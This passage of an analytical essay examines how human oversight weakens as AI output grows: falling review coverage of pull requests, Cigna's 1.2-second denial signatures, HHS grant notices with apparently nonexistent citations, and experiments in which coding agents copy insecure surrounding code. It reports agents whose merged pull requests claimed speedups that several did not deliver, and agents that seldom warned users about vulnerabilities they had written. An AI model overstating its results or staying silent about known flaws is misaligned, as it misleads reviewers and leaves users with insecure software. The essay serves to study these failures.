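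Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to AI but cannot say how much of the rest it caused. Total pull request volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent.

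Because volume tripled, the percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there are now 310 in the same length of time. About 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310. The number with a human review that included comments also rose, from about 39 to 65, so people were doing more reviewing but covering a smaller share of the output.

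The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature within two weeks. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Perhaps reviewers had been finding little in much of the review that was lost, or the automated reviewers were catching the same errors.

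But a revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Roughly,

share reverted = share faulty × share noticed × share undone

If the share of faulty changes doubles from 2 to 4 per cent while the share of faults that anyone notices halves because fewer people read the code, the revert rate stays the same. Entrenchment also lowers the share of noticed faults that lead to a revert, because undoing a change takes more work once other code depends on it, and developers then tend to patch the fault or work around it.

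He et al. acknowledge that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and maintainability problems. Less reassuringly, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold in their data, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They cannot tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Security flaws can also go unnoticed in merged code for a long time.

Some errors would almost never cause a revert. A change that fails to make software faster, for example, breaks nothing, so nobody has a reason to undo it. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests in which coding agents claimed to make software faster. They re-ran 30 that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine showed no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs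 that the tests did not cover.

Maintainers' decisions still gave some indication of whether a fix worked. Of the 23 rejected fixes that Qi and colleagues could run, only six delivered what they claimed, compared with 18 of the 30 merged ones. The rejected fixes were tested more crudely, on workloads built mostly by agents, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. The acceptance rate also rose from 31–37 per cent to 70 per cent as an agent's record in the project improved, whereas fixes that came with tests were accepted no more often than others. It is reasonable to trust an agent that has done well before, but an approval given for that reason is weak evidence about the particular change.

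Reviewers are now using AI to cope with the volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of surveyed developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. The results do not suggest that this removes the difficulty of keeping up, although teams may adopt AI review because their volume is already heavy.

### Seconds per decision at Cigna

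An older case from health insurance shows how little time an approval can take. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, with The Capitol Forum, reported on the insurer Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial.

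According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in this way during two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds, and former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records. Yet each patient received a letter, with a doctor's signature, stating that the care was not medically necessary.

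One patient, a physician, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so appeals would reveal few such errors.

Cigna disputes this account. In its published reply, it describes PxDx as simple code matching, with no algorithms or AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna pays 94 per cent of claims in this process automatically, and a physician can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but it gives no figure for how long the reviews take. Patients sued in 2023. A judge let part of the case proceed in 2025 without deciding its merits, Courthouse News reported.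 In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the two sides were still asking for more time to gather evidence.

The software is far simpler than a language model, but the signature raises the same problem as the approvals in Manji's account. The law treats a doctor's decision as a safeguard. The letter presents the outcome as a doctor's decision, but the process described in the documents is closer to a batch command.

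### Required oversight as a licence

Ben Green makes a broader argument about such safeguards in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Many policies let governments use algorithms in important decisions provided that a person oversees the result. Legislators assume that the person will catch harmful decisions, but Green notes that hardly anyone has examined whether people can do so. If they can't, the requirement makes matters worse, because it removes an objection to a flawed system without fixing the flaws, and the system goes into use with less scrutiny.

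The argument depends on how badly people oversee algorithms, and the evidence on that is mixed. Automation bias is real, but in most of the experiments described earlier, people rejected most of the wrong advice. Green's conclusion is strongest where the overseer has a second per case and no access to the file, and weaker where the overseer has time, independent information and the power to refuse, as the outside doctor in the Cigna appeal did. That case is a reason to demand a proper review, and dropping the doctor's signature would not have helped the patient.

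A second reply is that lawmakers can require an overseer and also set conditions for the role. Bodkin and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do. The Act does not specify how much understanding is enough.

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", which would test understanding directly at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. An independent auditor chooses a recent piece of work and, at short notice, asks the people responsible to explain it. They may use AI to find and display material during the meeting, but not to produce answers. Each important question about the design, the code and the process must get an adequate answer from at least one of them. A failed audit pauses any release that depends on the work until the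 team has filled the gap in its understanding.

An invented example in the paper shows what such an audit might find. A team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes on the best. Every pull request was reviewed, and all the automated checks passed. The team lead explains the design well and says that the software ignores any test that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the software instead fills in the missing results with typical values. A version with an unfinished test could therefore be chosen as the best, and nobody knows whether this has happened.

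Auditors can detect a widespread problem without examining everything. If a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99 per cent chance requires 17 audits if f is 25 per cent, and 90 if f is 5 per cent.

The prospect of an audit might also make people check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. Staff could become scapegoats for systems they can't control. The proposal tries to limit this risk by making the team responsible as a group and forbidding penalties for individuals.

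Nobody has yet piloted these audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of staff time. Green's objection could apply to the audits too, because a company might point to a passed audit to deflect questions about its work. A pass would certify only that people understood what they had accepted. In a second invented example, an engineer passes despite a faulty analysis, because they can explain what was done and admit that one step has no justification.

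## Generated text in policies and official documents

The invented hospital's form got its authority from a single committee. Government documents vary much more in authority. Neither a note between officials nor a published report binds anyone, but other people can cite the report as the department's view. A grant condition binds every organisation that wants the money.

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, citing seven articles in support. Two apparently do not exist, and three more did not appear in the journals HHS named. In *Hennepin County v. HHS*, a federal judge blocked the new policy in August and remarked that such references are typical of AI, although nobody has established that AI wrote them.

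### New conditions for the grants

Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in 2009. According to Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the money must go to programmes that are "medically accurate and age appropriate". For 2026 Congress provided $101 million. About three quarters is for Tier 1 grants, which repeat programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work, and the rest is for Tier 2 grants, which develop and test new ones. A separate $35 million pays for abstinence education.

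On 23 June 2026 HHS published two notices inviting applications, one for each tier. Recipients would have to teach "sexual risk avoidance", which the plaintiffs call abstinence-only education under another name. They would also have to teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how the body functions when healthy. HHS wrote that girls who learn it "are much more likely to remain abstinent" than their "body-illiterate peers".

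Three days later, HHS ended most of the existing grants two years early because it judged that they no longer fitted its priorities. South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026) reports that 53 of 67 grants were ended, while Common Dreams reports 53 of 66.

Two county governments, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education organisation called SIECUS sued in July.

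### How a legal assistant checked the references

On 4 July, eleven days after HHS published the notices, a legal assistant on the plaintiffs' side tried to find all seven articles. She first searched Google for each author, title and journal, and found exact matches for two. For the other five, she checked the contents of the cited journal issue or the publisher's online archive, then searched academic databases and the authors' own publication lists. One of the lawyers, Kate Talmor, described the results in a sworn declaration.

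| Reference in the notices | What the search found |
| --- | --- |
| Hall and others (2012), on causes of unintended pregnancy | No such article in the journal issue or on Hall's CV |
| Polis and Zabin (2012), on fertility knowledge | Not in the named journal; the same authors published a similar title in another one |
| Manhart and others (2011), on overlapping sexual relationships among adolescents | Not in the named journal; Manhart's similar article elsewhere is about adults aged 18 to 39 |
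| Klaus (2004), on abstinence and fertility awareness among at-risk youth | Nothing by Klaus on the publisher's website |
| Sinai and others (2012), on how well fertility-awareness methods prevent pregnancy | Not in the named journal; a similar article elsewhere does not deal with abstinence |
| O'Donnell (2009), on the definition of health promotion | Exact match |
| Hebert-Beirne and others (2017), on pelvic health lessons in schools | Exact match |

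The evidence against some of these references is stronger than against others. HHS gave pages 1 to 8 for the Hall article, but the printed articles in that issue start at page 388, so the reference cannot be right. The Klaus reference is best described as "apparently invented" because it cites a work from a small institute, and searching a website cannot rule out a 2004 pamphlet that was never put online.

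The Manhart reference is the most misleading. HHS used it to support a statement about how adolescents make sexual decisions. The real article's title includes "Urban 18-39-Year-Olds", which the notices replace with "Adolescents". Anyone who looked up the original would have seen from its title that it was about a different group.

HHS also repeated some of the errors within its own documents. The Manhart and Sinai references appear in both notices, so either staff copied them from one to the other or both notices came from the same draft. The Tier 1 notice contained six of the seven references, and five of them were faulty.

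### Who signs between the notice and the classroom

HHS's *Defendants Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes how an application becomes a grant. Federal staff and an independent panel score each application out of 100 points. The Office of Population Affairs, working with a senior political appointee, then recommends which applications to fund. An award is final only when a grants management officer issues it, again in coordination with an appointee.

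Applicants first had to turn the conditions into their own plans. The notices required them to describe how they would build sexual risk avoidance into their programmes, and the panel would score the answers. Successful Tier 1 applicants would have six months to pilot an approved programme and a year to fully implement it. If they later departed from the agency's priorities, HHS could end the grant.

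So at least three groups of people would approve something after the notice was issued and before the lessons reached a classroom. As HHS describes their work, they all judge applications against the notice, and none is asked to check the notice against the research. A signed award would show that a programme met the conditions, but it would add no evidence that girls who learn body literacy stay abstinent for longer. A teacher given the finished lesson plan might still reasonably think that several experts had checked that claim.

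It is much less clear who approved the notices. In their account of the references, the plaintiffs do not identify who wrote or checked them, and HHS has not volunteered the information.

The two sides also disagreed about when the text took effect. HHS argued that the notices were only a step towards a decision, since neither the wording nor the scores determined who would get the money. The plaintiffs replied that the conditions were already settled and that applicants had to meet them to be eligible. The plaintiffs' account better fits what applicants did. Applications were due on 23 July, so organisations had to write the conditions into their plans within a month. Some asked HHS which existing programmes would satisfy the body-literacy requirement, but according to Hennepin County, HHS would not name any.

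Some of the wording in the 2026 policy had already appeared in July 2025, when HHS set conditions for existing grant holders that included avoiding content that "encourages, normalizes, or promotes sexual activity for minors". A federal court struck down the 2025 policy that October, partly because the conditions were too vague to follow, and HHS did not appeal. Much the same phrase then appeared on a web page of agency priorities, which the 2026 notices required recipients to follow, and in the letters cancelling grants. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the requirements as recycled, in some places word for word. HHS answered that the 2026 documents reflected further consideration by the agency.

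Officials brought that phrase back through ordinary copying, less than a year after a court had struck it down. Nobody has suggested that AI wrote it.

### What the court blocked

On 19 August, federal judge Cooper (2026) barred HHS from implementing the 2026 policy until he reaches a final decision in the case (*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). He granted only part of what the plaintiffs wanted. A preliminary injunction is temporary and rests on a judgement that the plaintiffs are likely to win.

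The main ground was the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", meaning roughly that it is unreasonable or that the agency has not reasonably explained it. In the passages of his opinion that Common Dreams quotes, Cooper accepted that HHS may form its own views on teenage pregnancy, including whether it is worth preventing, but said the agency may not impose conditions that Congress did not intend or that the agency has not explained. Congress had wanted to fund a range of approaches, and HHS had not rebutted the evidence that teaching abstinence alone generally fails to delay sex or reduce pregnancy. Cooper also called body literacy "a nebulous concept".

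The references also counted against HHS. Public Citizen's *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*, a press release from one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, quotes Cooper's remark that HHS "(remarkably)" cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" in question. According to the plaintiffs, HHS did not defend the references. It argued instead that courts should defer to an agency that changes its priorities and explains why.

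Correct footnotes would probably not have saved the policy, because it would still have conflicted with what Congress intended and with the evidence on abstinence teaching. The faulty references probably did not cause the policy either, since several of the conditions dated from the 2025 notice and the references mostly supported the newer material on body literacy. If a model did produce the references, it may only have supplied support for a decision that officials had already made. In the hospital, by contrast, the doctor had no view on the interval until she read the draft.

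HHS's Tier 1 notice required body literacy as something with known benefits, but HHS undercut that claim in the Tier 2 notice by offering money to test whether body-literacy programmes work. The plaintiffs treated this offer as an admission that nobody had yet shown they work.

Blocking the policy did not undo what HHS had already done under it. Cooper did not restore the cancelled grants, worth about $67 million, because it was unclear whether he had the authority. By 20 July the Planned Parenthood affiliate had laid off ten people. A study of a programme for young men in the legal and child welfare systems needed two more years, but King County had moved money from elsewhere to wind it down. In September the two sides were still arguing over a request to hold the funds, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings. These losses show how little a correction can achieve once people have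 acted on a document, but they don't measure the harm done by false references, because they came from the cancellations, which HHS attributed to its priorities.

### Whether AI wrote the references

The plaintiffs argued that because five of the seven references were bad, it was "reasonable to infer" that HHS had probably used AI to draft the notices. Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) reports that HHS did not answer the *Washington Post*'s request for comment.

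The errors are consistent with a language model having written the references. A model that writes a reference without looking it up chooses likely tokens, so it can combine a real researcher, a plausible title and a well-known journal in the right field into a reference to a paper that never existed. Three of the five faulty references look like this, with real authors attached to slightly altered titles in the wrong journals.

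But people misremember titles too, and they copy references from other people's lists without opening the articles. How far the errors should move anyone depends on how much more often AI produces them than careless people do:

odds after seeing the errors = odds before × (chance of such errors with AI ÷ chance of such errors without AI)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI supplied the references. If AI is 20 times as likely as a person to make such a set of errors, that probability rises to about 90 per cent. If AI is only five times as likely, it rises to 68 per cent. I have not seen a measured value for this ratio, though five out of seven would be a remarkable error rate for a person working carelessly from real sources.

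Cooper did not need to decide who or what invented the study, because an agency that supports a condition with a study that does not exist has failed to explain itself.

The remark became more definite as others repeated it. The plaintiffs had offered an inference, and the judge had described a typical sign of AI. Techdirt's headline, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), presented this as an instruction from the court, but Cooper's one-page order does not mention AI or references.

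The evidence of AI use is better for an earlier document, the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which the White House released in May 2025. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* recounts that the *Washington Post* found dozens of the report's footnotes contained "oaicite", a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in references it generates. The marker is direct evidence of where a footnote came from, but the footnote may still be accurate, since a chatbot with a search tool can return a real study. The grant notices contain references that are plainly false, but the evidence of where those references came from is only indirect.

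### Reports and drafts that bind nobody

The children's health report was an assessment led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and imposed no conditions on anyone. His department later issued the grant notices. The first version of the report had 522 footnotes, and HealthDay reports that at least 21 of the links led to dead pages and that several of the cited studies did not exist. The *Post* published its findings on 29 May 2025, the same month the report came out.

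The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes reports on current threats. Outside researchers found that some references in its 2025 reports were AI-generated or otherwise wrong. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect. ENISA issued a revised version that corrected some of the links.

South Africa's government withdrew its draft national policy on AI after journalists found that at least six of the draft's 67 academic references were fabricated.

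These counts come to about 5 per cent for the ENISA report, 9 per cent for the South African draft and, counting only dead links, 4 per cent for the children's health report. The percentages cannot be used to rank the documents because they measure different faults. A dead link can point to a real study on a page that has since moved, and an incorrect footnote may only have the wrong address, but a fabricated reference is worse than either. Two of the three counts are also minimums.

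The responses differ more than the error rates do. One possible explanation is the force of the documents. A draft is fairly easy to withdraw because nobody has to follow it yet, and an agency can replace a report on its website in an afternoon. The HHS notices were already becoming entrenched, with applicants, a deadline and money attached, and it took a court order to stop them. Another possible explanation is that HHS wanted the policy, which it defended in court without defending the references. An agency that had made an honest mistake in a condition it didn't much care about might have corrected the notices within a week. With only one case of each kind, the two explanations can't be separated.

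In all four cases, people outside the institution found the errors after publication. The same pattern would likely appear even if official review worked well, because journalists don't hear about the false references that officials delete from drafts. Nobody can calculate how often review fails without knowing how many drafts officials corrected.

### Errors without a reference to check

A reference is easier to check than most sentences in a policy because it gives an author, a title, a journal, a year and often a page, and checking any one of these can reveal that the reference is false. The legal assistant needed no medical training to see that an article was missing from a journal's table of contents.

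The grant notices contain several kinds of problems that are harder to detect. The Sinai article is real but did not support HHS's claim about abstinence. To discover this, somebody had to find the article in a different journal and understand what it measured, which takes longer than a search and requires access to the article.

HHS gave no source for some of its other requirements. For example, young men were to learn how "repeated or artificially stimulated arousal" may affect brain development. The director of SIECUS told the court that this has no medical or scientific basis and cited health organisations in support. Without a source to look up, which is how the other claims were caught, checking this one required an expert, and HHS could have answered with an expert of its own.

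Vague wording is even harder to check. A reader can't look up whether a lesson "normalizes" sexual activity, because the phrase makes no definite claim that could be false, yet an organisation can lose its grant over it. In 2025 the court had complained that the earlier conditions set a "we-know-it-when-we-see-it" standard.

In 2023, HHS pointed applicants to its own list of programmes that evaluations had shown to work. The 2026 Tier 1 notice does not mention the list, and only someone who remembered the earlier notice or compared the two would spot the omission. HHS may well have dropped the list deliberately, but if a model drafting a document left out a safeguard by accident, the result would look the same.

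The people who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues likewise caught far more typing mistakes than errors that required knowledge of the rules. Public cases will therefore over-represent errors that are easy to find. Suppose that 100 official documents contain a false reference and 400 contain a wrong threshold or deadline that a model supplied. If outsiders discover half of the first group and 1% of the second, the public learns of 50 false references and four wrong rules. People would conclude that false references were the main problem, although wrong rules were four times as common. These numbers are invented, and the true ratio of wrong rules to false references could be far smaller. We can't estimate it from the known cases, because they consist almost entirely of errors that are easy to find.

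False references are a sign that nobody opened the source, which gives readers good reason to distrust the rest of the document. The children's health report and the grant notices were both worth a closer look for this reason alone.

Fabricated citations may not remain a warning sign. Software can easily check whether a cited article exists, and an agency could run that check before publication. The check would not catch a wrong deadline or an unsupported claim in the main text, and readers would no longer see fake footnotes that prompt them to look for such errors.

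## Generated code as the pattern for later code

Programmers copied code from one another long before language models could write it. A developer who needs to encrypt a file or open a secure connection often looks for code that already works, pastes it in and adjusts it. The pasted code becomes part of the project's *repository*, which stores its files and their history of changes, and the next developer may copy it from there. Coding agents also read a repository's existing files before they add to it. Flawed code written by either a person or a model can therefore become the pattern for later code.

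### Insecure code from Stack Overflow

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues searched 1.3 million free Android apps for code from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions and answers (*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, 2017). They collected security-related snippets, labelled 1,360 by hand and trained a classifier to judge the rest. The classifier rated 1,161 of 3,834 distinct snippets, or 30 per cent, as insecure.

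Security-related snippets turned up in 200,672 apps, 15.4 per cent of the total, and 97.9 per cent of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. Most of the affected apps, 180,388 of them, contained the same insecure snippet. It makes an app accept any certificate a server presents, so the app cannot tell a real server from an impostor. The other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps.

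Copying also spread good code. Secure snippets for hashing, which turns data into a short fingerprint, appeared in 4,012 apps, while insecure ones appeared in only 14.

Readers had posted warnings under the snippet that makes apps accept any certificate, and developers generally copied insecure snippets with warnings more often than those without. The warnings didn't necessarily encourage copying, because popular posts attract more critics as well as more copiers. Insecure answers with warnings averaged 16,534 views, compared with 10,001 for those without.

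Fischer and colleagues could not prove that the apps' code came from Stack Overflow, since a third source could have supplied both the website and the apps. Far more apps matched code in questions (198,347) than code in answers (40,786). This is consistent with a third source, because people who ask for help often post code they already have.

### Looking for AI code in popular projects

*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looks for a similar spread of AI-written code in changes made to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects from January 2022 to mid-2025, and in more than 7,000 code changes linked to publicly catalogued *vulnerabilities* (flaws that an attacker could exploit). According to its summary, AI code is concentrated in routine work such as tests, documentation and the code that connects components, while people still write most of the core logic and security settings.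 Near-identical insecure templates recur in unrelated projects, which Wang and colleagues attribute to developers using the same models. Where review is shallow, flaws introduced by AI last longer and spread to more files and projects.

The last two findings would be direct evidence that generated errors become entrenched in real software. But they depend on knowing which code AI wrote, and most projects don't record that.

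Wang and colleagues therefore built a detector from five existing programs for recognising AI-written prose. The most precise program checks each file first, and the detector labels the file as AI-written if that program's confidence that AI wrote it is above 90 per cent. Otherwise, the detector averages the scores from all five programs, counting the most precise one twice, and labels the file as AI-written if the average is 0.53 or more.

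The detector was tested on about 40,000 human-written files from 2008 to 2010 and the same number of files produced by 11 language models. It classified 71.8 per cent of the files correctly. It flagged 72.2 per cent of the AI files, and 71.6 per cent of the files it flagged were AI-written. Because the two groups were equal in size, these figures imply that it also flagged about 28.6 per cent of the human-written files.

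If t is the true share of AI-written files, the detector should flag

share flagged = 0.722 × t + 0.286 × (1 − t)

so it would report 28.6 per cent even in a project that had never used AI. Solving for t gives the last column of this table, which is a calculation from the published figures.

| Type of file | Share flagged as AI | Implied true share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TypeScript (a programming language) | 45.4% | 39% |
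| Documentation | 38.6% | 23% |
| Core logic | 34.5% | 13% |
| Java (a programming language) | 25.4% | −7% |
| Tests | 22.3% | −15% |
| Configuration and data | 9.7% | −44% |

A negative share is impossible, so the detector's error rates in real projects must differ from those in the test. The test compared old human code with new AI code, so the detector may have been partly detecting the code's age. TypeScript has the highest flagged share, but the human half of the test contained no TypeScript, because the language came out in 2012. Nobody knows how often the detector mistakes human-written TypeScript for AI-generated TypeScript.

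The results over time are also hard to believe. Wang and colleagues put AI's contribution at 60 to 68 per cent throughout 2022, although ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of that year.

The flagged shares also contradict the summary, since the detector flagged more core logic than tests. Wang and colleagues give no count of the recurring templates and do not report how long the flaws lasted or how they measured the depth of review. Both claims are plausible, but the paper's evidence does not establish them.

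Insecure templates can also appear in unrelated projects because developers copied the same code. The snippet that accepts any certificate reached 180,388 apps before any of these models existed. A detector that treats regular, formulaic code as a sign of AI would label such copied code as AI-written, making the copying look like the work of a shared model.

The results on vulnerabilities are less alarming than the summary. By the detector's labels, people introduced more than 75 per cent of them, and those attributed to AI were about as severe as those attributed to people, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of ten. The study is inconsistent on whether AI does more harm than good. In one analysis, for every programming language, AI introduces a larger share of vulnerabilities than it fixes, while in another it fixes more than it introduces throughout 2022.

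*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) identified AI-generated files without a detector by searching GitHub for comments in which developers credited an AI tool. In 7,703 such files from February 2024, a standard scanning program found no identifiable weakness in 87.9 per cent. This method makes fewer mistakes about who wrote the code, but it misses developers who used AI without saying so. The study also removed duplicate files before analysis, so its data cannot show how often others copied the flawed ones.

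### The same task in different surroundings

An experiment can avoid the problem of tracing where code came from, because the researchers control what the agent reads and keep what it writes. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the surrounding code.

They scored each kind of surroundings by S, the share of attempts that both worked and passed the security tests. Vulnerabilities *propagate*, by their definition, if

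S(insecure surroundings) < S(no related code), or

S(insecure surroundings) < S(secure surroundings)

The first comparison measures the harm done by bad examples. The second also includes the benefit of good examples, so it can show propagation even if bad examples do no harm.

In the first part of the experiment, the agents had to build a small web application from a written specification. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks. The folder next to the new application was either empty or held up to five finished applications that the agent did not need. Sun and colleagues had prepared working secure and insecure versions of each finished application. They ran ordinary tests on the agent's application and attacked it with prepared exploits.

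The experiment tested GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of applications that worked and were secure was on average 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbouring code than with an empty folder, and 4.4 points higher with secure neighbouring code. The agents had no instructions to look at the neighbouring code.

The effect depended on whether a neighbour's flaw could occur in the new application. When Sun and colleagues used neighbours whose flaws did not apply to the task, the results changed little and in no consistent direction. So the agents seem to have picked up particular patterns from bad code nearby rather than becoming careless in general.

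The second part used real software in C and C++, languages in which a program can crash or expose data if it writes outside the memory set aside for it. Sun and colleagues took 20 known vulnerabilities from five open-source projects, including the video software FFmpeg, deleted the code around each one, and asked an agent to fill the gap. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included the necessary safety check or lacked it. The researchers then ran the finished program on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

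One task came from OpenSC, software for smart cards. The agent had to write code that built a file path, and another file in the project did nearly the same thing. When that file checked the path's length first, GPT-5.6 Sol included the check in its own code. When the file had no check, Sol left it out, and the test input crashed the program.

Five models, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, produced secure results less often in insecure surroundings than in secure ones, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points. It was largest for Sol, whose results were secure 91 per cent of the time in secure surroundings and 42 per cent of the time in insecure ones.

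The comparable gap for the web applications is 7.8 points, and the 3.4 points cover only the harm from insecure neighbouring code. Sun and colleagues could not split the 35.4 points this way because an agent can't complete part of a real project without the code around it. They suggest that the 35.4-point gap is larger because the real-project tasks force the agent to rely on existing code.

The researchers also chose tasks in which copying was possible. Of 804 vulnerabilities whose repair changed only one function, 253 had sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers reviewed about 50 of these and kept 20. The 35.4-point figure therefore applies when the project already contains code similar to the new code, which is common but far from universal.

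### Warnings, and what the agents reported afterwards

Developers often tell an agent to follow the style of the existing code. This instruction strengthened the effect of the surrounding code, whether secure or insecure. With GLM 5.3, the harm from insecure surrounding code rose from 4.5 to 9 points, and in the C and C++ projects the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code widened to between 39 and 55 points.

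Sun and colleagues also tried a warning: "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it." In the web tasks, it brought Claude Opus 5 back to the level it reached with an empty folder, but it did not help Sol. Secure neighbouring code also helped less with this warning than with the instruction to follow existing style. The agents apparently relied less on all existing code without getting better at telling good patterns from bad ones.

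A general reminder to follow good security practice improved results in both kinds of surroundings. With that reminder, Sol produced secure code in every attempt in secure surroundings, but in only 68 per cent of attempts in insecure ones. Across all five models, the gap in the C and C++ projects remained between 11 and 32 points with either the warning or the reminder.

The agents could often find the flaw when asked. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable code from three of the models and asked each model whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. On average, the models identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9 per cent of cases. In a separate copy of the same conversation, the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way, and in 76.5 per cent of cases it cited other code in the project with a similar flaw.

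Both figures have limitations. A model's explanation is itself generated text and may not describe what produced the code. The comparison between surroundings is better evidence that existing code mattered, because it does not depend on the model's account. The question about bugs may have prompted a search the agent would not otherwise have made. The researchers also asked only about code they knew to be flawed, so the result includes no false-alarm rate.

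The agents rarely mentioned the flaw without such a question. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8 per cent of its vulnerable results, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9 per cent, and the other three models never did.

### A loop that needs no retraining

In these experiments, the flawed code influenced the agent without any retraining because it was in the agent's context. The approved template led the invented hospital's search assistant to answer "six weeks" in the same way. An agent can write a flawed function on Monday, a developer can merge it, and another agent can copy it on Tuesday, even if that agent runs a different company's model. Repairing the function immediately stops later agents from copying the flaw from it.

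Sun and colleagues warn that this cycle could amplify over time, particularly as people review a smaller share of the code. They studied only one step of it, but their figures allow a rough projection. Sol, the model with the largest gap, failed to produce secure code in 9 per cent of attempts when the surroundings were secure and in 58 per cent when they were insecure. Suppose that the failure rate rises in a straight line between these two points, and that each round of new code takes only the previous round as its pattern. If s is the share of flawed code in one round, then

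share flawed in the next round = 0.09 + 0.49 × s

If all the code starts out flawed, the flawed share falls to 58 per cent, then 37, then 27, and settles near 18 per cent. If all of it starts out secure, the flawed share rises to 9 per cent, then 13, then 16, and settles at the same level. The 0.49 corresponds to k in the dark-room experiments, the share of an error that passes from one generation to the next. Because it is below 1, the flaws do not spread to all the code. They persist because agents also make new mistakes, and the number of flawed places keeps rising as the codebase grows.

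This illustration is pessimistic in some respects. It uses the most affected model on tasks chosen for their known flaws, counts every failed attempt as a flaw, and includes no review or repair. Real repositories also keep their old code, so the share would change more slowly in either direction.

### Instructions written for agents

Agents also learn how a project works from files written for them. An agent often starts a task without the knowledge of a team's habits that a human newcomer picks up from colleagues, so many projects keep a file listing which commands to run, how to write tests and what to leave alone. The file is usually named AGENTS.md, an open format, or CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reads. Such a file is an unusually direct kind of written procedure, because the agent can load it at the start of each task and act on it.

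For *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), Zarzycki checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found one or both instruction files in 26.3 per cent of them, and in 59.6 per cent of the 89 most popular. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports higher figures, 66.2 per cent of high-popularity repositories and 50.2 per cent of low-popularity ones, so estimates depend heavily on which projects and files researchers count.

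The typical set of instructions in Zarzycki's census has 818 words. Almost all sets contain rules, but 74 per cent of the instructions give no reason, and only about one project in ten cites an incident or other evidence for any of them. An AI model did the labelling, and its agreement with a human reader was limited on some questions. People who retold the story of the poisonous berries also passed on the rule without the reason. A developer who finds an unexplained rule in an instruction file can't easily tell whether it still serves a purpose, or whether anyone ever had one in mind.

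AI models wrote some of these rules. Claude Code has a command that reads a repository and drafts the file, and the command's standard opening line appears in 11.5 per cent of the sets. In 17.7 per cent, the *commit* (recorded change) that created the file carries a marker showing that an AI tool took part. These markers undercount AI's role because some tools don't add them and some projects, including 7.5 per cent of those with rules on commit messages, prohibit crediting AI.

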